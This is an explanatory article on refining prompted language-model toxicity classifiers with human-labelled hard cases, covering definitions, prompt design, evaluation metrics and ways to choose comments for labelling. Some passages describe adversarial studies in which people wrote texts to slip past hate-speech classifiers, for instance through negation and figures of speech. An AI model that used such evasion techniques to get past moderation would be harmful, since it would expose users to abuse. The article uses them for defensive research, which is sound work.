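# Refining language-model toxicity classifiers with human-labelled hard cases

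## What is a prompted toxicity classifier, and how is it refined with hard cases?

Toxicity is the usual term for rude, hateful, threatening or abusive language. Forums and social media platforms detect toxic comments automatically because there are too many comments for people to read. A prompted toxicity classifier does this with a large language model, the type of general-purpose text program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its operator writes a guideline defining what counts as toxic, puts it in the model's instructions (the prompt) along with a comment, and uses the model's answer as the verdict. The operator does not change the model's weights, the internal numbers set during training.

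Hard cases are comments that the model gets wrong or classifies differently from one run to the next, or that people can't agree about. They tend to show where a guideline is vague or where the model misapplies it, so operators collect them, ask people to label them, use the labels to correct the prompt, and test the result before starting again. This cycle is called the refinement loop, and one pass through it is a round.

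### What counts as toxic

There is no generally agreed definition of toxicity. Perspective API, a widely adopted toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, defines toxic language by its likely effect, as "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable" language that is apt to make someone leave a discussion. *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) instead defines it by content, as hate speech, abusive language or sexual harassment. A courteous paragraph arguing that one ethnic group is inferior is clearly toxic under the second definition, but people could disagree about whether it is rude or would make anyone leave. A definition can also be too broad. Atil and colleagues point out that some earlier researchers counted every swear word as toxic, which would include the one in "you are f\*\*\*ing beautiful".

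People also disagree about how to define hate speech, which is narrower than toxicity. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks down 20 definitions from research papers, platforms, official bodies and chatbots into 14 distinct elements. Almost all the definitions include a target and some kind of hostile content, but they differ on whether to list protected characteristics, whether to count coded or ironic hate, and what to exempt.

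Platforms make these choices differently. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* protects veterans and victims of major violent events as well as more familiar groups, and YouTube may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic material. Twitch, the live-streaming site, sorts harmful messages into four categories with eight subclasses, and *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026) uses the same scheme for its measurements. A single company's rules can also change. The Intercept (2025) reported that when Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, the new examples permitted "Migrants are no better than vomit" but still forbade "Muslims make me want to throw up".

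A classifier's score on a dataset measures how well it agrees with that dataset's definition of toxicity. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2025) gives mismatched definitions as a reason why hate speech classifiers are hard to compare. Categories cause a similar problem. In *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied messages to and from chatbots and found that toxic texts often fit several categories at once, so a test that permits one label per text can mark a correct answer wrong. During refinement, labellers and model should therefore work from the same guideline. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the model misjudged a comment or applied a different definition.

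### From guideline to prompt

A toxicity classifier's prompt can be very short. The one in *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) contains a sentence assigning the model the role of toxicity classifier, a one-sentence definition close to Perspective's, the comment, and an instruction to return one of two fixed answers with no explanation, so that software can parse the result. A second version adds that the recipients are aged 13 to 21, which changes the standard but not the definition.

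A prompt can allow answers other than yes or no. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) offers four options, ranging from "very toxic" to "not toxic" and including "hard to say", and counts either of the top two as a flag. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) builds up its prompt in stages, starting with a bare question, then adding definitions, then descriptions of five levels of toxicity, and finally a few-shot examples section, which contains a few comments with their correct answers.

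OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written for a model that OpenAI trained to apply whatever policy its user supplies, recommends four parts:

- an instruction that fixes the task and the form of the answer
- definitions of the key terms
- criteria for what violates the policy and what doesn't
- four to six short examples near the boundary, from both sides of it

The guide also advises against words like "generally" and recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person. In early testing, the best length was 400 to 600 tokens, or very roughly 300 to 450 English words.

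The model may still not apply the guideline as its writer meant it. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that trivial choices, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, can change a model's output. The effect of the definition also varies between models. When Melis and colleagues gave three small models different definitions of hate speech, Llama-3 missed less hate speech but wrongly flagged more harmless text, while Mistral wrongly flagged less of it. On two of three datasets, Llama-3 did best with no definition at all, though the researchers suspect that one of those test sets had leaked into its training data. Adding examples doesn't reliably help either. Of the four models that Atil and colleagues tried, only GPT-4o got better at spotting toxicity with few-shot examples, and it needed at least three.

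In the older approach, people label thousands of comments, and a training procedure adjusts a classifier's weights until its outputs match the labels. The classifier never receives the written policy and has to infer the rule from the examples, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. Changing the policy therefore requires retraining, whereas the operator of a prompted classifier can edit a sentence in the prompt. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, warn that this is harder than it looks. Models do not reliably follow instructions in a prompt, and every rewording needs to be evaluated before anyone relies on it.

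Trained classifiers can still be more accurate than prompted ones, and they are cheaper to run. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. In tests by Atil and colleagues, RoBERTa, a small language model they trained further on their own labels, judged 79% of texts correctly, against 78% for the best prompted model. With only 982 test texts, the one-point gap could easily be due to chance, and newer models have since replaced the prompted ones they tested.

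Perspective API, the best-known trained classifier, was still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw will end the service after 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users move, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and says demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Chance and Chang (2026) observe in *Policy Over Purpose* that platforms are turning to language models instead.

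### One round of the loop

Suppose a forum's guideline defines toxic comments as rude, hateful, threatening or abusive, and adds that slurs are toxic. A user posts this (the slur is left out here):

> My neighbour: "[slur]s ruin everything." Funny guy.

The user may be mocking the neighbour or agreeing with him.

The operator first runs the prompt on a batch of comments, and the model flags this one, which is a likely result. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied the difference between using a word and mentioning it, for instance by quoting someone. They tested models on counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose hateful claims, and GPT-4 misclassified 8.89% of the replies as hate speech. The rate was 28.57% for replies containing quotation marks and 7.23% for the rest, but only a handful of replies contained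 quotation marks, and the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Smaller models can do far worse. In tests by Melis and colleagues, Llama-3 misclassified 93.75% of a set of sentences denouncing hate speech.

Next the operator gathers the hard cases into a hard pool. The neighbour comment could enter the pool because its author appeals, or because the model labels it toxic on three runs and harmless on two. Reversed decisions are another source. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* describes five posts that the company removed and later reinstated, including a video about a 19th-century Indian revolutionary whose name is also a caste slur.

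People then label the pool, each working alone from the guideline. They need to see what a reader of the forum would see. In a case before the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, a moderator who could not see the other seven images in a post removed one image containing slurs. A second reviewer upheld the removal, and Meta reversed it only after the Board had picked the case. On the forum, two of three labellers read "Funny guy" as sarcasm and mark the comment harmless, and the third marks it toxic. Labellers often disagree on hard cases, and this disagreement is informative because all three notice that the guideline has no rule about quotation.

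The operator now corrects the prompt. OpenAI published a procedure for this step in 2023. The missing rule could be based on Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which lets users repeat slurs to condemn or report them if their intention is clear, and says Meta may remove the post if it isn't. The forum chooses a milder rule, under which quoting a slur to report or condemn it is not toxic, and the model should answer "unsure" if the purpose is unclear. The operator adds an example of each case and gives the labellers the same new text.

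Corrections like this can work well. Gligorić and colleagues told GPT-4 that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, added examples, and had the model reason step by step. Its error rate on counterspeech fell from 8.89% to 1.55%, but the share of real hate speech it correctly flagged also fell slightly, from 80.0% to 77.6%. The instruction alone and the examples alone each achieved about half of the improvement.

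Adding definitions to the prompt does not always help. Chance and Chang studied a related task, distinguishing slurs that a community has reclaimed from slurs meant to wound. Adding definitions brought the outputs of four systems closer to the community's own labels but moved those of two others further away. One of the four, ShieldGemma, had become more lenient towards both kinds of slur and was no better at telling them apart.

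Before using the new prompt, the operator tests it against the old one on a gold set, a collection of texts that have trusted human labels and were not used in the correction. The test leaves out the neighbour comment because the operator wrote the new rule with it in view. If the new prompt scores higher, it also helps to check what improved. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) used an automatic method to improve a small model's prompt for labelling news-site comments. Most of the gain vanished once they stopped requiring the labels in a prescribed order, so the improved prompt had mainly taught the model to format its answers.

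If the new prompt passes, the operator deploys it. The model now labels the neighbour comment "unsure", and software passes it to a moderator, who reads the thread, sees that the author is disputing the neighbour's views, and leaves the comment up. Some new comments are hard in ways the guideline still doesn't cover, so the process repeats.

### Counting the errors

Testing the classifier requires metrics, and the most obvious one is misleading. Suppose a forum has 100,000 comments, of which 2% are toxic, and its classifier catches 90% of the toxic comments but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

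| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, here 1,800 of 2,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags, here 4,900 of 98,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, here 1,800 of 6,700, or about 27%, so nearly three of every four flagged comments are harmless. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either of them is low. Here it is 0.41.

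Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 94.9%. It looks excellent because 93,100 of the 94,900 correct verdicts are for harmless comments that the classifier didn't flag. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate and catch no abuse.

Chance-corrected agreement deals with this by asking how much two labellers agree beyond what luck would give them. For two labellers the standard measure is Cohen's kappa:

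κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Here the two labellers are the classifier and the trusted labels, which agree on 94.9% of comments. The classifier labels 93.3% of comments harmless, and 98% are harmless according to the trusted labels. By chance, they would agree on "harmless" 91.43% of the time (0.933 × 0.98) and on "toxic" 0.13% of the time (0.067 × 0.02), so expected agreement is about 91.6%. This gives a kappa of 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0 for the classifier that flags nothing.

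Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of labellers and handles missing labels. People don't score especially high on it either. The six students who labelled texts for Atil and colleagues reached 0.56 on toxicity after three rounds of training. Chance and Chang found kappas between −0.10 and 0.30 between automatic systems and community members on reclaimed slurs. About 59% of the uses in their collection were reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than most of the systems.

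Precision also depends on how common toxicity is, so published figures are hard to apply elsewhere. On the test set of Atil and colleagues, where 47% of texts are toxic, GPT-4o had a precision of 70% and a recall of 85%, which implies that it flagged about a third of the harmless texts. At the same error rates, its precision on the forum would be about 5%. Its actual precision would probably be higher, since harmless texts from hate speech datasets are harder to classify than ordinary chat, but a test on the forum's own comments is needed to measure how much higher.

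Even a careful operator can finish a round with a classifier that is worse than its test results indicate. With bad labels, people misjudge the hard pool and the operator writes their mistakes into the prompt. With error drift, a correction fixes errors on one kind of comment but causes errors on another, so different users are affected even if the total number of errors falls. With circular evaluation, the test texts or their labels depend on the classifier being tested, which makes the improvement look larger than it is.

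## What did hard cases do for classifiers that were trained rather than prompted?

Researchers were using classifiers' mistakes to improve them before anyone prompted language models to moderate comments. From 2019 onwards, several teams asked people to write or find texts that fooled a trained classifier, retrained the classifier with those texts added to its training data, and then asked people to fool the new version. These classifiers are small and old by 2026 standards, but some of the teams compared hard cases with ordinary ones in controlled experiments.

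### Writing texts to fool a classifier

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an early small language model, on about 115,000 labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They then asked crowdworkers for messages that the classifier would label safe but that would be unacceptable in a friendly online conversation with a stranger. After collecting 1,000 such messages, they retrained the classifier. They repeated this process twice, accepting only messages that both the original classifier and the latest one wrongly labelled safe. For comparison, they collected 3,000 offensive messages from crowdworkers who were not trying to evade a classifier.

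People wrote differently when they had to get past the classifier. About 18% of the ordinary messages contained profanity, compared with 1% to 3% of the messages that fooled the classifier. Those messages used more negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. Fooling the classifier also got harder, with workers averaging 4.6 out of 5 points in the first round and 1.6 in the third.

The final classifier had an F1 of 0.68 on unseen fooling messages from all three rounds, compared with 0.42 for one trained on the same number of ordinary messages. The original classifier scored zero, but only because the researchers had discarded every message it caught. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, retraining raised recall from 82% to 86% but lowered precision from 85% to 71%, so the share of flagged comments that were harmless nearly doubled. The classifier trained on ordinary messages kept a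 precision of 82%. The final classifier probably lost precision because every fooling message was offensive but few contained an obviously offensive word, so it learned to flag innocent-looking text without seeing enough harmless examples of such text.

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) collected both kinds in *Learning from the Worst*. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators produced 41,255 texts, of which 54% were hateful. From the second round on, half the texts were other texts with small edits that reversed the correct label, for instance by changing the target of an insult from black people to the local council. Other annotators checked the texts that fooled the classifier, and two experts settled disputes.

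The annotators fooled the classifier with 54.7% of their texts in the first round and 27.7% in the fourth, although they had become more skilled. Nearly all of this fall had happened by the third round. On test texts from the fourth round, macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful texts, was 0.61 for the first classifier and 0.76 for the last. About half of the test texts came from annotators whose writing the classifier had never seen in training. Vidgen and colleagues had introduced this precaution after the second round, when they held back some annotators' texts and found that scores dropped substantially because the classifier had partly learned the habits of particular writers.

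The classifier was also tested on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short sentences that covers 29 kinds of hateful and harmless statement. Its accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, but this probably overstates the improvement, because in the second round the annotators had worked from a list of known weaknesses much like the ones HateCheck tests. After training on the first round's texts, which were 65% hateful and included no paired edits, the classifier got only 67% of HateCheck's harmless sentences right, which was worse than before. By the end it got 93% of them right.

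The four rounds made the classifier much better at judging texts written to fool it, but apparently not at judging real Reddit posts. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, later tested the classifiers from all four rounds on Reddit posts written between 2017 and 2022. Macro F1 was 0.60 for the first classifier, 0.59 for the last, and lower for the two in between. On sentences containing newly coined words, the first classifier scored 0.65 and the last 0.57. Other researchers had labelled the Reddit posts, so a difference in definitions may hide some improvement.

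### Comparing ways of finding hard cases

Inventing texts that fool a classifier is slow, and people run out of ideas. For this reason, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, collected 10,996 German texts over four rounds, using a different method in each. Their seven annotators studied or worked at a university, and two more people joined for the last round. A second person checked the texts, and the researchers decided disputed labels.

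In the first round the annotators wrote texts freely. In the second they mostly checked machine translations of the English texts from Vidgen and colleagues, keeping those that fooled the German classifier. For the third, the researchers ran the classifier on a million newspaper sentences. Newspapers rarely print hate speech, so nearly everything it flagged was likely to be a mistake. The annotators checked 3,227 flagged sentences and found only 48 hateful. In the last round they mostly edited difficult texts to reverse their labels.

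To compare the methods fairly, Goldzycher and colleagues added 800 texts from each round to the original training data and tested the resulting classifiers on the German version of HateCheck. The table's last three columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Source of the 800 texts | Share hateful in that round | All of HateCheck | Neutral statements about protected groups | Direct threats |
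|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 46% | +2.8 | +46.4 | −7.9 |
| Translations | 74% | +1.2 | −31.4 | +5.7 |
| Newspaper sentences | 1.5% | −2.1 | +45.0 | −27.1 |
| Label-reversing edits | 39% | +1.3 | +57.9 | −37.9 |
| Mixture of all four | 42% | +9.8 | +55.0 | −7.1 |

The translations were mostly hateful, and training on them made the classifier better at catching threats but more likely to flag neutral statements. The newspaper sentences had the opposite effect. The mixture did far better than any single method, and training on its 800 texts gave about four-fifths of the gain from the full training set of 7,701. With the full set, macro F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.82 on the researchers' own test texts but fell slightly on ordinary web texts.

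These texts were hard for the classifier but mostly not for people. The annotators were told to avoid the grey area of the definition. After texts quoting hate speech caused disagreements in the first round, Goldzycher and colleagues asked the annotators to hint at the author's own view in future. The ambiguous comment about the neighbour would not have met this standard. The experiment is therefore good evidence about correcting a classifier's plain mistakes, but much weaker evidence about cases on which people disagree.

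### Running many more rounds

Four rounds may be too few to judge the method. Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), though on a different task, deciding whether a sentence follows from a given paragraph. They kept the cost down by using only ten paragraphs.

In every round, three separate groups of crowdworkers each wrote 550 sentences. One group tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each round, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third wrote without a model. Other crowdworkers checked the labels, and the researchers discarded sentences on which the checkers disagreed too much. This left about 7,000 sentences per group. The main test was a set of roughly 1,000 sentences that researchers had written without a model.

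For the first four rounds, training on the ordinary sentences gave the most accurate model. By the twentieth, training on the sentences written against the updated model worked best, with 26% fewer errors than training on the ordinary ones, and the sentences written against the fixed model came second. Wallace and colleagues suggest that varied and difficult examples help only in large numbers because a small set of them is hard to learn from. Each one also cost about twice as much as an ordinary sentence.

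The sentences remained useful when the researchers trained a different model on them. Its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 85.8% with the sentences written against the updated model, and to 83.1% with the ordinary ones. But as with the Reddit posts, training on hard cases helped mainly on similar texts. On two standard tests with material from outside the ten paragraphs, all three models did about as well as the model they started from.

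### Finding hard cases in live traffic

A company with a running service can look for hard cases in what its users write. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI did this for the moderation classifier it offered in 2022. The classifier's categories included hate, harassment, violence, self-harm and sexual content. Some kinds of content were very rare. Hateful threats, for example, made up 0.017% of sampled user prompts, or about one in 6,000, so people labelling random prompts would hardly ever have seen one.

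The team used active learning, which selects the texts whose labels should help the classifier most. The current classifier scored a large random batch of traffic, and people labelled a selection from three sources: a random sample, texts with high scores, and texts with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. In an experiment with three rounds of about 2,000 labels each, 3.1% of the texts chosen this way were hateful, compared with 0.17% of randomly chosen ones. The classifier also improved more in every category than with random selection.

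Some apparent hard cases are labelling mistakes. To find them, Markov and colleagues split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model classify the other half. They then audited a random sample of the texts where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of that sample had wrong labels, people relabelled all the texts with mismatches.

The team also looked for phrases that the classifier treated as toxic in themselves. They deleted words from a training text for as long as its score stayed high, then looked at what remained. In one case, this was "all immigrants.", including the full stop. Of the 21 training texts that contained it, 17 were labelled as undesired. Those texts came from HateCheck, a test suite designed to expose weaknesses in classifiers, and OpenAI had introduced this weakness by training on HateCheck.

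The team's remedy was a set of 69,000 artificial examples. Many came from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filled with either a group of people or an object such as a black blanket, so that neither the group's name nor the insult was enough on its own to make a sentence hateful. The team measured the effect by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The area rose from 0.42 to 0.55 for hate but fell from 0.17 to 0.09 for graphic violence. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from the service's real traffic then raised the figure for hate much further, to 0.84.

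### Training language models on their mistakes

More recent work applies similar ideas to larger language models, which often need fewer labels. *SMARTER*, a method from Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025), has a model write one explanation for a post's correct label and another for each wrong label. Further training then makes the model more likely to write the explanation for the correct label and less likely to write the others.

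Nghiem and colleagues tested this extra step on HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts labelled hateful, offensive or normal. With 256 labelled posts per category, or 768 in total, it raised the macro F1 of a small Llama model from 0.58 to 0.64. Ordinary training on the full dataset, about 17 times as many posts, gave 0.72. The score of 0.64 also depended on the model's earlier training on a general collection of toxic posts with explanations. Hard cases can't explain the gain, because the researchers picked the posts at random. They suggest that choosing posts by difficulty might improve the results.

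Other researchers do select hard cases, by running a model several times on the same text and keeping the texts that it judges correctly on some runs and wrongly on others. *GuardReasoner* (2025) and *DT-Guard* (2026) both describe training stages of this kind, though for the related task of screening users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. *DT-Guard* argues that the model can already reach the right verdict on such texts and needs to learn to do so consistently.

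Training on hard cases may help only slightly. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), which concerns the same task, researchers ran a model four times on each training text and added extra copies of the difficult ones, those it judged correctly two or three times. Further training on this enlarged set improved results only marginally. When they instead trained the model on the difficult texts with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, scores rose on some tests but the overall score fell.

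All these models still learn a fixed standard. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a model with 9 billion parameters to read the policy along with each text. Its training data includes the same text under contradictory policies, with opposite labels, so the model can't rely on memorising which texts are bad. This reverses the approach of Vidgen and colleagues, who edited the text and kept the standard fixed. In the developers' own tests, *CoPE* was at least as accurate as much larger models of the time in seven areas, including hate speech and harassment. Models like *CoPE* and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard combine training with prompting.

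### What carries over to prompts

The need for balance almost certainly carries over to prompted classifiers. An operator who adds rules only for the toxic comments that the classifier missed is likely to flag more harmless ones, as Dinan and colleagues did. Operators therefore have good reason to include examples from both sides of the boundary, as OpenAI advises, and to test each new prompt on ordinary comments as well as hard ones. It also makes sense to gather hard cases from several sources, because each one tends to supply one kind of mistake.

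Hard cases also improve the guideline. Vidgen and colleagues revised theirs after every round. Goldzycher and colleagues had to clarify theirs when annotators could not agree whether migrants from countries such as France and the United States counted as a protected group, and an expert then reviewed the first-round labels. Prompting has an advantage here because a prompted classifier can use the new wording at once, with no training labels to correct.

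A prompt can't practically include as many corrections as a training set. At 20 words each, the texts from Vidgen and colleagues would come to more than 800,000 words, against the few hundred that OpenAI recommends for a policy. Adding examples can also lower performance. In tests by Nghiem and colleagues, 16 examples raised GPT-5-chat's macro F1 on HateXplain from 0.56 to 0.62 but cut GPT-4o-mini's from 0.50 to 0.29. Because of the difference in volume, the finding that hard cases overtake ordinary ones only after several rounds does little to predict the effect of adding a dozen corrections to a prompt.

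Operators therefore have to compress many hard cases into a few rules. This can work well when the cases share a cause that somebody can describe, such as quotation. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.68 on HateXplain for a prompt with extra rules learned from a few hundred labelled posts. That is close to the 0.72 that Nghiem and colleagues got from full training, though the test posts may differ. A few well-chosen past decisions can also largely replace a written rule. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), models given earlier moderation decisions from the social network Bluesky did about as well as models given written policy, although the F1 of 0.59 was not high. Mistakes are harder to fix this way when nobody can describe their cause. Thousands of counterexamples in a training set can cancel out a false association with "all immigrants",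 but that many won't fit in a prompt.

Large language models are also unlikely to gain as much as the trained classifiers did, because they start from a higher level. On the test texts of Goldzycher and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 0.81 with no examples and 0.83 with five, while the small German classifier needed four rounds of retraining to get from 0.62 to 0.82. Part of the initial gap is artificial, because the annotators had chosen many of the texts for fooling the small classifier and not GPT-4. All five language models in the comparison misjudged the same 30 texts both with and without examples. All 30 were harmless, and many opposed hate speech or reported hate crimes.

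## Which comments should people be asked to label?

People can label only a small share of the comments on a busy forum, so the operator has to choose which ones. In theory, choosing well saves a lot of work. The MIT course notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets* give a simple case in which the error rate after n labels is proportional to 1/n if the examples are chosen at random and to 1/2ⁿ if they are close to the boundary between the classes. In that case, ten labels near the boundary cut the error about a thousandfold, compared with tenfold for ten random ones.

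In practice, the operator doesn't know where the boundary is and has to rely on signals that a comment may be hard. The classifier plainly gets some hard comments wrong, and people disagree about others. A signal can be good at finding one kind but poor at finding the other.

### Split votes

The operator can run the same prompt on a comment several times and see whether the verdict changes. This works only if the model's output is partly random, which depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the model always picks the likeliest answer. Hu (2026) ran models this way in *Safety-Flag*, and their error rates barely changed between runs.

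Vote entropy measures how evenly the votes split. If p is the share of runs that call the comment toxic, then

H = −[p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)]

For a 3–2 split, p is 0.6, and the entropy is 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971. A 4–1 split gives 0.722, a unanimous vote gives 0, and an even split would give the maximum of 1. The operator sends people the comments with the highest entropy.

Five votes are a small sample. If a model calls a comment toxic 70% of the time, all five runs will still agree about one time in six. How often the runs disagree also depends on the model and the temperature. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) used models to label patterns of distorted thinking. Chance-corrected agreement across five runs was 0.78 for GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.5 but about 0.53 for GPT-4o at 0.7.

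More runs make the estimate more precise, but they can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined such errors in answers to trivia and science questions, counting an error as consistent if 15 further runs all repeated it. It then tested a method that measures how much a model's answers vary. For one small Llama model, the method's AUROC (the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one) was 0.88 when the errors varied between runs, but 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, when they were consistent. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones, so split votes may reveal a smaller share of errors as models improve.

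Consistent errors can be common on difficult questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the sets, and in 48% of those the majority answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often but were slightly more accurate. Most toxicity judgements are easier than these questions, so the error rate when labels agree is probably lower for comments, but the experiment shows that a unanimous vote can be weak evidence.

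### The model's confidence

Getting a confidence score takes only one run. The model can state a number, for example from 1 to 10, or the operator can read the probability that the model assigned to its answer. If the model answers without reasoning first, the share of votes at a temperature of 1 is an estimate of this probability, so repeated runs add little. Some services hide the probabilities, and Hu could not get them for GPT-5.4 mini.

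Hu tested six general-purpose models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on about 1,400 texts from seven safety benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks cover toxic language, and the others cover topics such as harmful requests to chatbots. All six models were overconfident, meaning they were right less often than their confidence implied. A simple rescaling brought the probabilities 2.8 to 6 times closer to the truth but didn't change which texts had the lowest confidence. Choosing hard cases depends on whether the errors are among those texts, so overconfidence matters less for that than for deciding when to trust a verdict.

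Low confidence was a better guide to errors for some models than for others. Gemma-2-9B misjudged 17% of all texts. If people had taken over its least confident verdicts, the error rate on the rest would have been about 8%, averaged over every possible cut-off. For OLMo-2-7B the corresponding figures were 32% and 25%, so many of its errors were confident ones. Llama-3.1-8B's confidence was least reliable on harmless texts, which it usually got wrong. It flagged 85% of them, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 73 percentage points on harmless texts, compared with 3 points on harmful ones.

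According to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), 38% of the 0.5% of tweets that an automated detector scored as most hateful were offensive but didn't target a protected group. Labelling only comments with scores near 0.5 would miss such errors. OpenAI's labelling scheme for its 2022 moderation classifier could catch them because it covered texts with high scores as well as uncertain ones.

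A confidence score also doesn't explain why the model is unsure. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, let models choose between "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" and "inconclusive definition". A model should choose "inconclusive evidence" if, for example, a transcript is missing, and the case then goes to a senior reviewer. "Inconclusive definition" means the policy doesn't cover the case, and should prompt a policy change. For the comment about the neighbour, "inconclusive evidence" would suggest showing labellers the whole thread, and "inconclusive definition" would suggest adding a rule about quotation.

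Bachar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict when the moderation model was wrong, using these answers, stated confidence and several measures based on probabilities. The combination predicted errors better than existing single measures, but it needs some labelled comments for training and may need retraining when the prompt changes.

### Disagreement between models

An operator can also run several different models and collect the comments on which they disagree. Different models tend to give more varied labels than one model given reworded prompts. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, had four models identify the main argument in 1,260 public comments on a US food-assistance rule. Labels from different models overlapped much less than labels from the same model given different prompts, although some of the difference was only in wording. All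 four models were at least 92% accurate on the simpler question of whether a comment supported the rule.

Disagreement between two models reveals an error only if one of them is right. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the errors that this misses. Applied to toxicity, if two models wrongly flag shares p₁ and p₂ of harmless comments, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the share that both wrongly flag is

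p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two models wrongly flag 10% and 5% of harmless comments. If their errors are independent, both wrongly flag the same 0.5%, and the comments they disagree on include 90% of the better model's false flags. But when Gorbett and colleagues had models judge factual claims, the correlation between their errors averaged about 0.25. With that correlation, both models would wrongly flag the same 2.1% of harmless comments, and the comments they disagree on would include only 57% of the better model's false flags.

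Using models from different companies helped very little. In tests based on the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal activity, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more. Better models may also share more of their remaining errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer.

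Tan and colleagues report a more hopeful figure. A larger model from another family consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one model consistently got wrong. But a toxicity verdict has only one possible wrong answer, unlike their questions, so two models that are both wrong always agree. Comparing five language models, for example, would not have flagged any of the 30 harmless German texts that all five misjudged.

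Strong models may also disagree too rarely to fill a pool of hard cases. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three leading models applied the same detailed definition of hate speech to 392 chatbot conversations and disagreed on 13.5 in every 1,000, compared with 23 for three people.

### Existing labels, reports and appeals

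If some comments already have human labels, the operator can collect those on which the classifier disagrees with the label. This can catch errors that the model makes every time and that other models share, and it also catches labellers' mistakes. In *Improving Labeling Consistency*, the majority verdicts of people and models differed on 91 cases, which revealed two systematic mistakes by the labellers. The operator should therefore have people label these comments again without seeing either verdict. The method can't find comments that the labeller and the classifier both misjudged, or comments that nobody has labelled.

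Users provide some labels for free. An appeal against a removal points to a possible false flag, and a report of a comment that the classifier left up points to a possible miss. Both depend on someone noticing and bothering to complain. A slur in a group whose members all share the prejudice may never be reported, and people may report a harmless comment because they dislike its author. Reports and appeals help find errors, but their number is a poor measure of how many errors there are.

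### Variants of known failures

Once the operator knows about one failure, it's easy to write similar comments that test how far it extends. The neighbour comment could become:

> My neighbour: "[slur]s ruin everything." I've stopped talking to him.

> My neighbour: "[slur]s ruin everything." Smart man.

The first of these is harmless and the second is toxic. If the classifier flags both, it is probably reacting to the slur alone. Software can write such variants too. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) describes an earlier method by Levi and colleagues that generates difficult boundary cases and uses them to refine a prompt.

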